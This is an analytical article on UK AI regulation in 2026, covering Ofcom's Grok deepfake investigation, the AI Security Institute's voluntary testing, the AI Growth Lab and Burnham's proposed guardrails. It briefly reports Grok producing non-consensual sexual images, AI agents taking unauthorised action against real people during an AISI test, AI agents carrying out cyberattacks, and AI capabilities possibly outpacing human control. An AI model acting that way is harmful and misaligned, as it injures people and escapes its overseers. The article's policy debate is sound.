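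By 15 January, X had said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account creating intimate images of people. The company limited its promise to places where such images are illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). British law requires no more, because the Online Safety Act does not cover what people in other countries can see.

Musk accused Britain of wanting to suppress free speech. This is a weak objection to the Act's basic duties, since Ofcom checks a platform's systems and does not tell it which posts to delete. The objection is stronger against blocking the site, which would also cut off lawful posts. Ofcom acknowledged in February that blocking could affect freedom of expression, and said the law set a high bar for it.

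Kendall told her audience that sexualised deepfakes made without consent were "against British law", which was only partly true at the time. It was already illegal to share an intimate image of anyone without their consent, or to possess one of a child. But creating such an image of an adult, or asking someone to create it, became illegal only on 6 February, nine days after the speech.

The Act also had a gap, because it covers only services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom can investigate X if Grok posts an illegal image there, but if the separate Grok app gives the same image to one user, the Act generally does not apply unless the image is pornographic, and then it requires only age checks. Ofcom therefore said on 3 February that it could not investigate xAI over illegal images created in the app. The Information Commissioner's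 Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation into X and xAI that day.

Kendall knew about the problem before the scandal. In December 2025 she told a committee of MPs that the government would look at how to regulate chatbots, but she did not mention this plan in her speech at Bloomberg. The government also planned to ban "nudification" tools, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. Burton asked in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* whether the ban would cover Grok, which has many other uses.

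In September Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images spreading. By 14 October it had reached the stage in its investigation of X where it would decide whether the company had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had found that some users could still see pornography on X without proving their age, and the company had since changed its systems. Reuters had found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented.

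Ofcom does not appear to have announced a decision by early December, almost 11 months after it opened the case. Before it can find against X, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond.

X announced changes within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, so public pressure and the threat of a large fine worked far faster than the investigation. That speed mattered to women whose pictures were circulating in January. But a company that gives in to an angry minister can undo its changes once she leaves office, and the Reuters findings suggest that X's measures did not fully work.

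### What the AI Security Institute can do

Rishi Sunak's government set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By the time of the speech it had £240 million in funding and had tested 30 models. It also had more than 100 technical staff, and few other governments have comparable in-house expertise.

The AI Security Institute tries to find out what a new model can do before its public release. Its *Incident Report* explains that researchers sometimes give models access to the open internet and switch off some of their safety filters. This shows what a criminal might do after getting round the filters. Such tests can be dangerous. During one in July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

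AISI describes itself on its website as "a research organisation", and it is not a regulator. Companies give it access to their models voluntarily. It has no legal power to make them do so, and it can't delay a release or fine anyone. The website, which carries de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, still places AISI in DSIT, months after the government broke up that department.

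Ofcom can legally require X to provide information about deepfakes. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no equivalent power over AI companies, so it relies on their cooperation to find out whether a model could help someone attack a power station.

Under the voluntary arrangement, companies get free expert testing and may show AISI more of their work than they would show a regulator that could punish them. The institute can also change its tests as the technology changes, without waiting for Parliament. But the number of models tested does not show how often companies refused access, how long the testers had, or whether companies fixed the problems the testers found. Publishing those details would increase public confidence more than publishing the total.

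### "Pragmatic" regulation and the AI Growth Lab

Kendall described Britain's approach to regulation as "pragmatic", which in practice meant leaving existing regulators in charge of AI in their own fields and removing rules that held up useful products. The Regulatory Innovation Office, which the government launched in October 2024, works with regulators to speed up their decisions. Her examples were drones that carry blood for Guy's and St Thomas' hospital in London and street-sweeping robots on trial in Milton Keynes. Both are sensible uses of the technology, but neither raises the problems posed by a model that can write its own code.

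The AI Growth Lab would be a "sandbox" in which firms test products on real customers. The Financial Conduct Authority has run one for financial firms since 2016, but it can relax only its own rules. The Growth Lab would work across the economy, starting with areas such as healthcare, transport and professional services.

Under the government's proposal, a trial would go roughly as follows:

1. A firm identifies a rule that prevents it from using an AI product or makes the product impractical.
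2. Officials and regulators assess the risks and give the firm a licence, which relaxes that rule for a limited time and sets safeguards.
3. They supervise the trial, and can stop it and fine the firm if it breaks the terms.
4. If the trial goes well, the government can propose a permanent change to the rule.

The government had not decided whether to run the scheme centrally or leave each trial to a regulator. It said that some safeguards should stay in place, including consumer protections, workers' rights, fundamental rights and intellectual property rights. The rules that could be relaxed would then mostly be about procedure, such as who must carry out or approve a task. Many of these were written when only a person could do the work.

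However, some procedural rules also protect people. If a doctor has to check each scan, for example, they may spot a tumour that the software missed. A short trial with a few hundred patients could easily miss an error that affects one person in 10,000. Patients may also have little choice about taking part if their hospital has joined the scheme. A regulator could address some of these problems by requiring consent, compensation and a published report on every trial, including those that fail.

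There is also some doubt about how much the Growth Lab would achieve, since few firms told the ONS that regulation stopped them using AI. The lab might matter more to the smaller number of firms whose product the law does not allow at all.

Ministers can't suspend an Act of Parliament on their own authority, so any trial that relaxed a statutory rule would need new legislation. Parliament does not appear to have passed any for the Growth Lab by early December 2026.

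### The law that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the promise to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The deepfake ban took effect nine days after Kendall's speech, but the government had still not introduced a bill on advanced models.

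By the time Kendall spoke, more than 100 MPs and peers had backed a campaign by the non-profit group ControlAI for binding rules on AI.

The pressure grew in the autumn. In *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, Breese (2026) links this to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said AI companies were failing to act responsibly. Breese also cites reports that AI agents from American companies had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the US and Canada.

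Kanishka Narayan, by then AI minister, said at Labour's conference in September that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far surpass human abilities. His reasons were that Britain lacked the electricity and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

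Neither reason amounts to a ban. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed. A developer that uses other people's work without permission risks being sued, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. The courts have barely considered the question. When Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image generator, it dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

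Copyright law also applies regardless of how dangerous a model is, and a company that paid for all its data could still build a very dangerous one. The government is trying to end the shortage of data centres. According to Breese, DSIT estimated that Britain had 1.6 gigawatts of data centre capacity in autumn 2024, and the total is expected to reach between 3.3 and 6.3 gigawatts by 2030. His argument also leaves out models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain, which include nearly all the most advanced ones.

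Buyers said Britain had laws for particular sectors, such as medical devices and finance, and general emergency laws, but "nothing framed specifically at frontier models".

### The statements of 30 November 2026

On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Andy Burnham a letter about the growing risks. The next day Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript.

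The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain whether this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. They believed, also with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations", and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

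Burnham told the committee that humans had to remain in control. He proposed four principles for an international agreement, which Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls guardrails:

- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
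- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He hopes to agree them as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. AISI is to publish details of possible international standards before then. Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. After the hearing, he sent the MPs a two-page letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

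This was a large change from January, when Kendall had presented safety mainly as a way to win public confidence. But Burnham's guardrails were not yet binding. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. He told the committee that independent experts might work inside the AI companies. This would give the experts a much closer view than a test shortly before release, but the companies would still have to let them in.

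Liam Byrne, one of the committee chairs, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report, and asked whether the companies would accept Burnham's principles. Burnham replied that he had been talking to them directly, and that even some people in the industry were worried and thought governments should intervene. A company may have good reasons to keep technical details from its rivals, but when it alone decides what to redact, the public can't tell whether it is protecting trade secrets or hiding embarrassing results.

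Burnham promised one piece of legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water, extend them to data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Department for Work and Pensions had just suffered an attack that Burnham thought AI tools had helped to carry out. He said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The bill would protect the likely targets of AI-enabled attacks but would not regulate the companies that build the models.

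Kendall had published her own post that morning. She wanted the government to commit to the principle that humans would ultimately control AI. She did not object to AI helping to improve AI, as long as people stayed involved. She asked for more transparency about the most powerful models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and openness about serious incidents. Burnham's second and third guardrails are much the same as these requests.

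She wanted to move faster than he did, and wrote that Britain could not wait until the G20 meeting in November 2027 to make significant progress. But she did not think British laws alone could deal with the most serious risks, because the most powerful models were in the US and China. If AI was going to kill people in Britain, she wrote, "it can just as easily do it from abroad".

### Whether to legislate now

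Kendall's point shows that a British law would not be enough, but one could still be worth having. In the Grok case, Ofcom could investigate X, an American company, because it offers a service to people in Britain. Parliament could use the same principle to require any company selling an advanced model in Britain to give AISI access before release and report serious incidents. That would put two of Burnham's guardrails into law without waiting for the G20. It would add little work for companies that already cooperate, and would stop others from gaining an advantage by refusing. Britain might also find it easier to persuade other countries to adopt rules that it had already adopted.

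A law could also settle who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. James Arnott of the law firm Pinsent Masons told Breese that it appeared an agent itself could not be liable for fraud. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, argued that only the agents' developers and deployers could be responsible, because only they could have changed the outcome.

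Regulation takes years to have an effect, which is another reason to start early. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, its main duties came into force in 2025, and Ofcom was still working on the Grok case at the end of 2026. A bill on advanced AI that took as long would produce its first results around 2030.

The same Act also shows the danger of legislating for a fast-changing technology. It was written for social networks and search engines, and covered chatbots only in part. A law that defined advanced AI by today's methods or computing power might soon cover the wrong models. Some companies might also delay releasing their best models in Britain, which would slow the adoption Kendall wanted.

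Recursive self-improvement would begin inside an AI company, possibly with a model it had never sold. A British law on products sold in Britain would not cover that model if the company were in California or Beijing, which also supports Kendall's argument for international action.

Ministers would also have to decide which harms to tackle first. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said AI rules should protect equality, privacy and people's right to an effective remedy. A law on the most advanced models would not help someone who lost a flat because a landlord's screening software was biased. That would take a different, and probably much broader, law.

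PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reports that Narayan wanted to find a middle position between "boomerism" and "doomerism". On 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said the government would not "look to law alone". He was more open to a new law than he had been at the party conference, but he left ministers to decide what counts as necessary.

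In the same speech he compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate of four people. Earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little, he said, because the state could not enforce them. He was arguing that Britain needs expert institutions as well as laws, and AISI is a good example of one. But unlike the inspectors of 1833, who had a legal right to enter a mill, AISI still needs a company's permission to test its model.
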